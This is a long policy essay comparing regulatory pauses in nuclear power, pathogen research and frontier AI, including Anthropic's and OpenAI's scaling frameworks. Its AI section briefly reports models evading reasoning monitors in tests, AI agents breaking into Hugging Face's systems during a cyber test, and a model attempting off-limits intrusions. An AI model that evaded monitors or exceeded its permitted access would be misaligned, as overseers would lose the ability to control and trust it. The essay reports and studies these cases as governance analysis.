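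Rules and poor management combine in a similar way. Koomey says that companies began building many reactors with as little as a tenth of the design complete. A new requirement costs much more to meet after workers have poured the concrete than before engineers have drawn the part it affects, so each rule change could cost these companies more than if they had finished the design first.

A regulator can thus end an industry while approving every application it decides. Requirements that cost more than anyone will pay stop construction as surely as requirements that can't be met, and officials may never learn how many projects they prevented. Critics of unmeetable conditions would find these costly requirements harder to object to than New Jersey's waste rule, because an applicant could meet them by spending enough.

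### Licences that nobody used

Between 2012 and 2018 the NRC issued 14 combined licences, each of which allows a company to build and run one reactor. By September 2024 only two of the 14 reactors were operating, both at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. The owners of two others, at the V.C. Summer plant in South Carolina, abandoned them in 2017 after spending $9 billion. Nobody started building the remaining ten.

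Reviewers had approved those ten, so neither a refusal nor a missing safeguard kept the owners from building. The most likely reason is that cheaper power was available. Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* puts the cost of gas plants completed in 2023 at about $900 per kilowatt, roughly a twentieth of the full cost of Vogtle. A gas plant can also be running two to three years after a company decides to build it.

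Nordhaus could reply that the licences came too late, since the approved designs already included the cost of decades of rules. We can't tell from the unused licences whether that is true. But Eash-Gates and colleagues found that workers at Vogtle and Summer placed concrete eight to thirteen times more slowly than the nuclear industry's own estimates assumed. Quality checks may explain part of the gap, but its size suggests that the industry had forgotten how to build reactors or had never known how long the work takes.

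### States that lifted their conditions

If state laws were what kept reactors out, companies should start building once a state repeals its law. None of the six states that have repealed theirs since 2016 appears to have a new commercial reactor under construction. New Jersey and Illinois changed their laws too recently to test this, but companies have had ten years to start building in Wisconsin and nine in Kentucky.

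Kentucky's legislature followed its 2017 repeal with resolutions supporting nuclear power in 2023 and 2024. The state's utility regulator has since opened a case in which a local climate group submitted a paper on how to judge the economics of future applications (Shapero, in *Evaluating Economic Factors in the Consideration of Applications*). Wisconsin and Kentucky are fair evidence that their state laws were not the main obstacle. They provide little evidence about the effect of federal rules, which apply in every state, and a company might reasonably need more than a decade to plan and build a reactor.

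In New Jersey, the obstacle now seems to be money. Kaufman reports that the site of the state's existing reactors has room for at least one more large reactor. A failed bill would have lifted the waste condition and created a tax credit to help finance a reactor of about that size. The law that passed dealt only with the condition. Governor Sherrill set up a task force to study financing, among other things.

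### The federal changes of 2025 and 2026

On 23 May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to license reactors faster. In October 2026, the agency finalised its first major change to the reactor rules under the order, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). Applicants may now use test data from reactors built under Energy Department or military programmes, though they must still show that their own plant meets the NRC's requirements.

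The agency announced two more changes within a month:

- **Hearings.** Disputes over a licence often took years. The NRC now aims to finish most hearings in about a year and the simplest in six months, partly by starting them before its staff have completed their review (Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026)).
- **Outside experts.** The independent committee that advises the agency on reactor safety will concentrate on new designs and significant safety issues, instead of examining routine matters too (Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026)).

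These changes should shorten reviews, but they don't change the safety standards. If Nordhaus is right that most of the cost is in the design, shorter reviews won't make reactors much cheaper.

Proposals from July 2026 go further. One is a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing (Patel, 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*). Another would allow higher radiation exposure and drop the principle that plants must keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable". Eleven state attorneys general oppose the July proposals, arguing that they would let companies regulate themselves and put the public at risk (California Attorney General's Office, 2026, *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Trump Administration Continued Efforts*).

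A wave of new orders after the changes would fit both explanations, because demand and funding have also changed. Demand for electricity is rising again, largely because of AI and data centres, according to Morgan Lewis' *The Nuclear Industry at a Turning Point* (2026). Meta, Google, Amazon and Microsoft have all invested in reactors or signed agreements for nuclear power, ConstructConnect reports, and the Energy Department has put $800 million into two small-reactor projects.

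The order of events already slightly favours the economic explanation. Technology companies were signing agreements while the new reactor rules were still proposals, so demand brought buyers back before the rules changed. But the companies may have been counting on easier licensing, since Trump had ordered it in 2025.

Construction costs will be more informative than orders. Vogtle's reactors use a standard Westinghouse design, the AP1000, which companies could build again under the new rules. If the next ones cost far less, mostly because of savings on inspections, documentation and rework, that would be strong evidence for Nordhaus's view, especially if the savings were largest in the parts of the plant with the strictest safety requirements. Savings spread evenly across the plant, including ordinary buildings, would suggest instead that crews had gained experience.

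Koomey and Hultman's explanation would gain support if the NRC issued licences quickly and companies again left them unused once demand weakened or subsidies ended. It would also gain support if companies built reactors but went far over budget because of late parts and badly organised work. Neither result could come soon, since even if construction took only six years, as it did for St. Lucie 2, the first reactors would not be finished until the 2030s.

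## What the halts gained in safety and what they cost

Expensive safety rules can be worth having if they prevent accidents. Researchers have argued for decades about how the rules affected the price of reactors, but few have tried to measure how much they improved public safety. The most useful evidence comes from incident reports at American reactors and from Japan, where every reactor stopped after the 2011 accident at Fukushima.

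### Longer reviews and fewer incidents

*Splitting the Uranium Triangle* (Benson, 2022) compares the time each American reactor spent under licence review with its later safety record. Owners must report events such as unexpected shutdowns, safety system failures and radioactive releases above the limit to the NRC. The same reporting criteria have applied to every reactor since 1984, so Benson could use monthly counts of these reports for 115 reactors from 1984 to 2020.

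A reactor whose operating-licence review took 1% longer had about 0.4% fewer reported incidents. The estimate ranged from 0.27% to 0.51% when Benson changed the details of the analysis. Reviews averaged 21 months for licences issued before the 1971 Calvert Cliffs ruling and 82 months for applications filed after it. At 0.4%, that near-quadrupling corresponds to 42% fewer reported incidents (3.9^−0.4 ≈ 0.58), with a range of 31% to 50%.

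Benson compared reactors in the same month and adjusted for their age, so the industry's general improvement should not distort the result. Benson also controlled for each reactor's size and ownership, the experience of the firms that designed and built it, state politics, and incidents at similar reactors.

Benson acknowledges that the longer reviews may still not have caused the better record. Companies applied for an operating licence while they were building, so a company that ran short of money could lengthen its review without receiving any extra scrutiny. At Watts Bar in Tennessee, for instance, construction stopped for a time after the owner had applied. Adding construction time and cost to the controls hardly changed the result, which makes construction delays a less likely explanation. But an unusually careful owner might both take longer over its application and run its plant better,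 and Benson had no direct measure of care.

The comparison could instead understate the benefit of close review, because regulators probably looked hardest at badly built plants, and those plants may have gone on to have more incidents. Reports could also have fallen because owners reported a smaller share of incidents. The reported events are rarely serious, so a 42% drop in reports doesn't mean a 42% drop in the risk of a meltdown.

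The study is better evidence about thorough reviews than about halts. Benson found no link between safety and either the length of the earlier review for a construction permit or the number of documents a state filed in the case. One possible reason is that companies settled many details of design and operation only in the second review. If so, reactors became safer because of what the reviewers examined. A plant doesn't get safer while its owner waits for the NRC to write an environmental study, even though the 0.4% figure, taken literally, implies that adding a year's halt to a five-year review would cut reports by 7%.

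However, the method can't detect improvements that the NRC required of every reactor, because it compares reactors with each other. Most of the requirements that followed Three Mile Island applied to every reactor, and they may have been the most valuable thing any of the licensing halts produced. The typical reactor filed 97% fewer reports in 2020 than in 1984, but nobody can tell from these data how much of that improvement came from new rules and how much from operators gaining experience.

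### Japan's restart reviews

In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the cooling systems at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. About 160,000 people fled, according to Michigan Public's *Japan reactor restart sparks fresh fears over nuclear waste storage* (2026). Japan's 54 reactors had supplied around 30% of the country's electricity. The reactors still running went offline by their next maintenance shutdown, and by May 2012 none was operating.

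The government replaced its regulator, which had belonged to the same ministry as the officials promoting nuclear power, with an independent Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA). In July 2013 the NRA introduced new standards that every reactor had to meet before restarting. *The Restart of Nuclear Power Plants*, an explainer from Japan's Agency for Natural Resources and Energy, describes the main changes. Owners had to strengthen defences against earthquakes and tsunamis, put backup power where a disaster would not disable it, and prepare to limit the damage if the core failed anyway. They also had to plan for volcanic eruptions, tornadoes, forest fires and deliberate aircraft crashes.

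In August 2015, Sendai 1 became the first reactor to restart under the new standards. Two reactors at Ohi had restarted under provisional measures in 2012 but were idle again by then. The table counts the 33 reactors that Japan still classes as operable. It is based on the list in *Nuclear Power in Japan*, a guide from the World Nuclear Association, an industry body, with updates for one refusal and for two applications that their owner withdrew in September 2026.

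| Status in autumn 2026 | Reactors |
|---|---|
| Restarted | 15 |
| Approved but still idle | 3 |
| Under review | 4 |
| Refused | 1 |
| Application withdrawn | 2 |
| Never applied | 8 |

The NRA has approved 18 reactors and refused one, so its standards can be met, but meeting them is slow. The 15 restarted reactors took between 2 and 12½ years from application to commercial operation, with a median of about five years. *Japan’s Nuclear Power Targets from Impossible (2030) to Hardly Achievable (2040)* (Zissler, 2026) puts the average at nearly 14 years, but that figure covers every reactor that applied and relies on forecasts for those still idle. Zissler works for a think tank that favours renewable energy.

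The one refusal, of Tsuruga 2 in November 2024, came nine years after the application. According to JAIF, the Japanese nuclear industry's association, the NRA concluded that nobody could rule out either that a nearby fault had been active in roughly the past 120,000 years or that it continued under the reactor building. This standard puts the burden of proof on the owner. An editorial in the newspaper Asahi Shimbun, quoted in Nuclear Engineering International's *Japan’s nuclear regulator rejects Tsuruga NPP restart over seismic safety concerns*, defended that approach, arguing that regulators should lean towards safety when in doubt because a major accident does irreversible damage. The owner said it would apply again.

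Restarting a reactor required more than the NRA's approval. The government considers it essential to win local communities' understanding first, and power companies have agreements with local governments that give prefectures a say over some changes to a plant. Boiling water reactors, for example, need filtered vents, which relieve pressure in an accident by releasing gas. The prefecture has to approve the vents because using them would release some radioactivity.

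TEPCO, Fukushima's operator, restarted its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 reactor in January 2026, about eight years after the NRA accepted the basic design in December 2017. A separate NRA order barred TEPCO from operating the plant until December 2023, and Niigata's prefectural assembly cleared the way for a restart only in December 2025. Local consent can therefore explain about two of the eight years, and the NRA's order and the remaining safety work account for much of the rest.

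Residents could also go to court. In 2016, Japan's Institute of Energy Economics warned that local court rulings might hinder restarts, according to the World Nuclear Association. The institute still expected 19 reactors to be running by March 2018, but only five had returned to commercial operation by then.

The standards also kept changing after reactors had passed. In 2019 the NRA ordered changes at seven reactors it had already cleared because of a new analysis of a dormant volcano. The same year it refused to extend the deadline for building anti-terrorism facilities, and several running reactors had to shut down until theirs were ready. This is hard on owners, but it would be worse if the regulator could never act on new evidence like the volcano analysis.

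### The falsified data at Hamaoka

In 2014 and 2015, Chubu Electric applied to restart two reactors at its Hamaoka plant. In January 2026 the company disclosed problems with the earthquake data it had given the NRA, which stopped the review. An outside committee later reported that staff were suspected of understating how strongly the ground might shake, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026). Staff had felt pressure from senior managers over delays to the restart. Whistleblowers had raised the matter in 2019 and 2021, but management dismissed their concerns. In September the company withdrew both applications, and its president and chairman resigned.

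The Hamaoka case supports the halt in one respect. If Japan had let reactors restart on their owners' word, the plant might have been running for years with defences designed for too weak an earthquake. Hard conditions also give owners a strong reason to tell the regulator whatever will get a reactor approved, since an idle reactor loses money every day. The new standards can't have started the falsification, which had begun by 2012, before they existed. But the length of the review evidently did not make it thorough, because it ran for more than ten years before it stopped over the false data.

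### What Japan paid

The safety work cost $700 million to $1 billion per reactor, according to the World Nuclear Association. It also cites an industry survey in which eight companies put their total spending from 2011 to March 2017 at about ¥1.9 trillion ($17 billion). Some owners closed small, old reactors because they could not justify the upgrades.

Keeping the reactors idle while the regulator wrote standards, owners did the work and reviewers checked it cost much more than the upgrades themselves. Japan's economy ministry estimated that replacing the lost nuclear electricity cost about ¥3.1 trillion a year from 2011 to 2014, or ¥12.4 trillion in total, more than six times what the eight companies spent on upgrades over a longer period. The United States avoided much of this expense after Three Mile Island by having the owners of existing plants make many of the changes without a general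 shutdown.

Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, estimated how many deaths the halt caused, using monthly data for 2007 to 2014 from 21 large cities that are home to 28% of the population.

1. **Prices.** Power companies bought more fossil fuel and raised their prices, by up to 38% in the Tokyo region. Regions that had depended heavily on reactors generally saw larger increases, and the increases came at different times.
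2. **Electricity use.** Households used about 3% less electricity for each 10% rise in price, after a delay of about two months. The response was clearest in winter.
3. **Deaths.** More people die in very cold weather, and the researchers tested whether cold was deadlier when electricity cost more. It was, but only in hours below freezing.

They concluded that higher prices caused about 1,280 extra deaths in the 21 cities from 2011 to 2014. If the rest of the country had similar weather and reacted the same way, the national total would be over 4,500.

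The pattern fits the proposed cause well. Most Japanese homes use electricity for heating, the extra deaths appeared in freezing weather, and they were mainly from heart and circulatory disease, which cold is known to aggravate. The result also held when the researchers excluded the northern regions, where more people heat with kerosene or gas.

The size of the estimate is less certain. Neidell and colleagues appear to count the whole price increase as an effect of the shutdown, but prices also rose 14% in Okinawa, which had no nuclear power. Oil was expensive in those years, so some of the increase would probably have happened without the shutdown. The national figure also depends on an assumption about millions of people outside the sample. However, the estimate leaves out any deaths from the air pollution caused by burning more fossil fuel, which would raise it.

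The researchers point out that the accident itself killed fewer people. They cite a projection of 130 eventual deaths from radiation and an estimate of 1,232 deaths linked to the evacuation. The total of 1,362 is well below 4,500 but slightly above the 1,280 deaths they estimated directly.

This comparison doesn't settle whether the halt was a mistake. The benefit of the halt was any reduction in the risk of another accident at a reactor not yet prepared for one. To judge the halt by deaths, we would have to compare the 1,280 or 4,500 deaths with those that accidents might have caused had the reactors kept running between 2011 and their restarts, and nobody knows that number.

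### The risk assessment for pathogen research

The US government tried to estimate such risks in advance for gain-of-function research. During the 2014 pause, it relied on Gryphon Scientific's study, which covered laboratory accidents, deliberate misuse and the possible benefits of the work. The NSABB used the study to decide which experiments were of concern and whether safer alternatives existed. The board concluded that only a small subset carried risks serious enough to need extra oversight. It also thought some studies should not go ahead because their benefits would not justify the risk.

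People who accepted that there was a risk still disagreed about which experiments posed it. At the board's final meeting in May 2016, Rocco Casagrande of Gryphon said that the draft recommendations did not fit well with the firm's findings on the relative risk of experiments involving immune evasion. His colleague Corey Meyer suggested excluding some work that would leave a pathogen no more dangerous than its natural form. Some researchers doubted that any assessment could settle the matter.

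Findings about relative risk can help a funder decide which experiments to review first. Deciding whether to stop them also requires some idea of the absolute risk, meaning how often an accident would start an outbreak. The board recommended that the government consider collecting data on laboratory accidents, and Ryan Ritterson, also of Gryphon, wanted near misses included. Near misses are useful because they are much more common than disasters. Benson could study reactors only because their owners had been reporting minor incidents in a standard form for decades.

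### Counting accidents that did not happen

A government can add up the cost of replacement fuel or safety upgrades fairly well, but it can't count the accidents a halt prevented. It has to estimate that benefit by multiplying an assumed probability by an assumed loss, and the result depends heavily on the probability.

Suppose a country is deciding whether to shut its reactors for a year while it improves their flood defences. All the figures here are invented. The shutdown would cost $20 billion, a major accident would cost $400 billion, and no accident can happen while the reactors are off.

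| Assumed chance of an accident that year | Expected loss avoided | Result of the halt |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $40 billion | $20 billion gain |
| 5% | $20 billion | Breaks even |
| 1% | $4 billion | $16 billion loss |
| 0.1% | $0.4 billion | $19.6 billion loss |

Two people who agree on every cost can therefore reach opposite conclusions, and experience does little to settle their disagreement. If the country kept its reactors running for five years, its chance of avoiding an accident would be 77% at a yearly risk of 5% and 95% at a yearly risk of 1%, so five years without an accident are likely either way. Japan had one accident on the scale of Fukushima in about 45 years of commercial nuclear power, which suggests a yearly risk of roughly 2%, but a single event is a poor basis for estimating a rate.

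Whether a halt is worthwhile can also change while it lasts. If the risk starts at 10% a year, shutting the reactors is worth it. Once the flood defences are finished and the risk has fallen to 1%, each further year of waiting costs $20 billion and avoids an expected loss of only $4 billion. Someone who strongly supported Japan's shutdown in 2012 could reasonably object to keeping an upgraded reactor idle ten years later.

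For pathogen research, even the cost of a halt is hard to estimate, because nobody knows what a cancelled experiment would have found. The possible loss is also far larger, so tiny probabilities matter. Suppose, again with invented figures, that delaying a set of experiments for a year costs $50 million in lost knowledge, and that a pandemic would cost $10 trillion. The delay is worthwhile if the experiments have more than a 1 in 200,000 chance of causing a pandemic that year. An expert who puts the chance at 1 in 10,000 will want to stop them, while one who puts it at 1 in 10 million will want to continue, and no laboratory has a long enough record to show which of them is right.

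The same arithmetic applies to the benefits. If the experiments lowered the chance of an equally harmful natural pandemic by 1 in 10,000, that alone would cancel the risk that worried the first expert. But supporters of the research can't demonstrate a reduction that small any better than critics can demonstrate the danger.

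## What AI capability tiers require when safeguards are missing

AI companies have mostly avoided putting a number on the chance of a catastrophe. Their rules instead describe an ability that would make a model dangerous and the safeguards it would then need. A tier rule usually works like this:

1. The company describes the ability, such as giving a novice serious help with a biological weapon.
2. Its staff test new models for that ability.
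3. A model that has the ability, or comes so close that nobody can rule it out, enters a higher tier.
4. The tier calls for stated safeguards, such as filters against misuse or stronger protection against theft.
5. If the safeguards aren't good enough, the company holds back the release or, in the highest tiers, stops developing the model.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability tiers, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches "High" until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. At "Critical", the framework also requires safeguards during development, "irrespective of deployment plans", because a model that capable could do harm even if it is never deployed.

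Google DeepMind calls its tiers Critical Capability Levels. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework requires staff to write a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, before they release a model that has reached one of these levels. The EU's July 2025 code of practice is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign it define their own risk tiers and agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable.

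In each case, the company that wants to release the model also decides whether the safeguards are sufficient. At Google DeepMind, an internal governance body approves the safety case. OpenAI explained in April 2025 that its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. Management makes the final decision, according to The Decoder. Only the European code is backed by an outside authority, the European Commission, which can demand under the AI Act that a company restrict or withdraw a model.

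AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review of the 2025 version, objects that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI doesn't say how sure it must be that a safeguard works. The objection is fair, because one manager might think a risk "sufficiently minimized" at one in a hundred and another only at one in a million, and both could claim to have followed the rule. OpenAI also kept the option to "adjust" its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without similar protections, according to *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025).

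### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It called the safeguards for each tier AI Safety Levels (ASLs). According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

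The policy has changed eight times since. The table lists the first five changes, mostly from the version history that Anthropic (2026) keeps on its website.

| Version | Main change | Anthropic's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | More flexible requirements, with tests every six months instead of three | Rushed tests were of lower quality |
| 2.1, March 2025 | A new threshold for helping state weapons programmes, and two thresholds for AI research instead of one | To clarify which abilities need more than ASL-3 |
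| 2.2, May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | A "minor revision" |
| 3.0, February 2026 | A complete rewrite that separates Anthropic's own commitments from its advice to the industry | Vague thresholds, slow regulation, and top levels that no company could reach alone |
| 3.1, April 2026 | A clearer AI research threshold, and a statement that Anthropic remains free to pause | Readers had found the wording unclear |

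The change in version 2.2 looked small, but it came the same month Anthropic first put ASL-3 into force. When a company narrows a security standard just as the standard takes effect, it gives people reason to suspect that it couldn't meet the old one.

MarketNews' *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a Russian summary of Anthropic's announcement, gives the company's reasons for version 3.0. The first is that thresholds had turned out vaguer than expected, and there is good evidence for this. Two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic said Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower of its two AI research thresholds, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming hard and took judgements "more subjective than we would like".

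The last reason made the promise to pause hard to keep. If no single company can build the safeguards for the top tiers, a company that keeps its promise will stop while its competitors continue. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has an appendix of commitments that depend on what competitors do. Time magazine reported that Anthropic now promised to delay development only if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

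Version 3.1's wording on pausing is also very different from the 2023 promise. Anthropic says it may pause whenever it thinks fit, "even if not required by the RSP", but any company could say that without having a policy.

Anthropic has replaced the old promise with a roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on the risks from its models. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, the power to request an outside review of those reports and to approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for chemical and biological weapons to better match the danger Anthropic had in mind. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July and keeps the same structure of recommendations, roadmap and risk reports.

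### The threshold for faster AI research

One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. If models do much of the work of building their successors, AI capabilities might grow faster than people can test them. Version 3.0 set the threshold at making two years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, in one year. In version 3.1, Anthropic explained that it meant a doubling in how fast AI capabilities improve, not in how much each researcher gets done.

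In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic was preparing to list its shares. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares two versions of its prospectus. The earlier version said Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, the company said it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both November statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is heading.

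METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had doubted Anthropic's assessments for months. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied on a survey of how people used the models, which METR thought was too small and too loosely worded to provide much evidence about risk. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked that AI could speed up research substantially long before fully automating it.

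METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) covers the August report. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. If so, Anthropic announced the crossing about four months late.

In a companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI's help with the research. This doubling differs somewhat from the one in the threshold. METR's baseline was more recent and probably already faster than the 2018 to 2024 average, which would put Anthropic further past the threshold. But progress on well-specified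 tasks may overstate progress in general. Readers can't determine whether Anthropic met the threshold, because the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Anthropic did not have to stop when it met the threshold, because it had already replaced the rule that might have required a pause with one that mainly required it to explain itself. Under version 2.1, a model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress would have required safeguards beyond ASL-3, and under the original promise, a company without those safeguards would have had to pause. The November finding might not have triggered the older rule, though, because that rule was about what a model could do, not about a forecast.

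On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had voluntarily delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, moving the start from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the relevant passage of his announcement. Anthropic had decided that the next generation needed better security and better alignment, meaning that models reliably do what people intend, and it delayed the start to work on both. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

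*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it to improve future ones. The company had paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). It plans to publish a framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (EconoTimes, 2026).

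A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have finished a round of pretraining and had other work for its computers anyway. Outsiders can't rule that out from an essay. Amodei has at least offered a way to check, by giving outside evaluators such as METR employee-like access.

### OpenAI's first Critical model

A few months earlier, on 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached its own top tier for cybersecurity, Critical. A model is Critical if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a goal.

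The framework requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model, but OpenAI didn't learn that Astra might be Critical until it tested the model, which was already largely built. Any rule that relies on testing has this weakness. Anthropic's first policy included a safety margin meant to ensure that tests would give a warning well before a model became dangerous. In 2024 the company conceded that it couldn't yet predict confidently how large the margin was.

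OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. Earlier that summer, AI agents from OpenAI had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI stopped some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks afterwards.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) reports that the company was still holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. A significant number of other jobs were also on hold until staff had moved them to more secure systems. The new monitoring alone used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it covered.

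OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was Critical and declared the safeguards sufficient for release. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later, 27 days after the first warning. The top tier therefore delayed parts of the model's development and release, but only by weeks, and the Hugging Face incident caused some of that delay.

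The safeguards that OpenAI relied on were of four main kinds:

- **Refusals.** In tests with requests designed to get around its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.
- **Limits on users.** Classifiers looked for misuse, accounts that seemed risky got a more cautious model, and only a small group of testers had access to the most advanced cyber abilities at first.
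- **Alignment.** In one test based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards tried to break into off-limits systems 56% of the time, and Astra never did.
- **Monitoring.** Automated systems read the model's reasoning and actions and could stop anything that looked unauthorised.

A refusal rate of 91.5% would be a poor defence alone, since a determined attacker can try more than once. OpenAI's case depends on several layers together, and one of them, monitoring, had become weaker. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model, acknowledged that Astra was better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and could sometimes evade the monitors in tests that told it to try. OpenAI replied that it saw alignment as the main protection, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol. That is a reasonable answer if the alignment tests are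 reliable, but monitoring was meant to provide protection in case they weren't.

In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it also rates Critical. According to the system card, as quoted that month by the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, the new model was even better at evading monitors in some tests. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported on 1 December that both models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, so the result supports the Critical rating but doesn't show whether the safeguards work.

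Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its framework, including this rule, just as models were reaching the levels the framework had anticipated. The company may well need better rules, since the existing ones say little about dangers during training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document safety before continuing any major reinforcement learning run, but acknowledges that the company cannot yet make such documents as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants.

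There is also some doubt about who was checking for catastrophic risks. The Financial Times reported that in July, weeks before the Astra decision, OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed them, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### What supporters and critics expected

In March 2023 an open letter called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful models. In *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023), Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, argued that setting conditions was a better way to get a pause. He wrote that a pause needs a rule for ending it, and that companies and governments would more readily accept a demand that specified when to stop and what would allow work to resume. Researchers could already test what a model was able to do but not whether it was safe, so they could use capability tests to decide when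 a company must produce the safety evidence it lacked.

Holden Karnofsky made a related case in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), which he wrote for the Carnegie Endowment before joining Anthropic. He argued that people who disagree about whether a danger is near can still agree on what to do if it arrives. Such a commitment imposes little burden if the danger never comes, and it gives companies a reason to prepare.

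Siméon Campos objected in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023) that the companies had not said how much risk they would accept and had left key terms vague. He also feared that voluntary policies would make regulation seem unnecessary.

Karnofsky's point about preparation has held up best. Anthropic published its plans for ASL-3 in October 2024 and had the safeguards running seven months later. OpenAI did expensive security work before releasing Astra. Campos was right about vagueness, as Anthropic more or less conceded in 2026. But his fear about regulation looks too pessimistic, because GovAI says these policies provided a basis for laws in California, New York and the EU.

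Hubinger's argument has held up worst, because it depended on companies stopping when they reached a condition they couldn't meet, and Anthropic, his employer, withdrew its promise to do that before anyone could test it. He might reply that he always wanted governments to make such commitments binding, which would remove a company's fear of being overtaken by competitors under the same law.

### Slowing down alone

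In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) now thinks the 2023 call for a pause came too early, and asks what anyone would have done with the extra time. Models then could barely act coherently or deceive anyone, so he compares studying their alignment to doing human psychology on bacteria. He believes current models can teach researchers a great deal, and that even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the danger.

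In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still opposes a full stop, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, its benefits are large, and he thinks companies can build it safely. He prefers laws that require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators and that limit how fast AI can improve itself.

RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, put rough numbers on the case against stopping alone. Suppose the chance of a good outcome is 80% if a careful company leads, 60% if a careless one does, and 95% if they all slow down together. If the careful company stops, the chance falls by 20 points if the others continue and rises by 15 if its example persuades them to slow down too. Stopping alone is then worthwhile only if it has at least a 57% chance of persuading the others (20 ÷ 35).

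The required chance of persuading the others depends heavily on the safety gap between companies. If the rival would manage 75%, a 25% chance is enough (5 ÷ 20). Each company therefore has to judge how much safer it is than its rivals, which no company can judge well.

Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks Amodei's plan is too short in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than the US lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try hard for an international deal. If China refused, he would resume as slowly as he could without losing the lead. Six weeks matter little on this view, but they are a long time for the leading American companies, which Amodei says are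 rarely more than a few months apart.

### Limits on how capable AI may become

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had also organised the 2023 letter, published a statement calling for a prohibition on building superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly everything. The prohibition would last until there was strong public support for building it and broad scientific agreement that developers could do so safely and controllably. Unlike a company's tier rule, it would prohibit development from the start. The statement didn't specify who would measure scientific agreement or how much public support would be enough.

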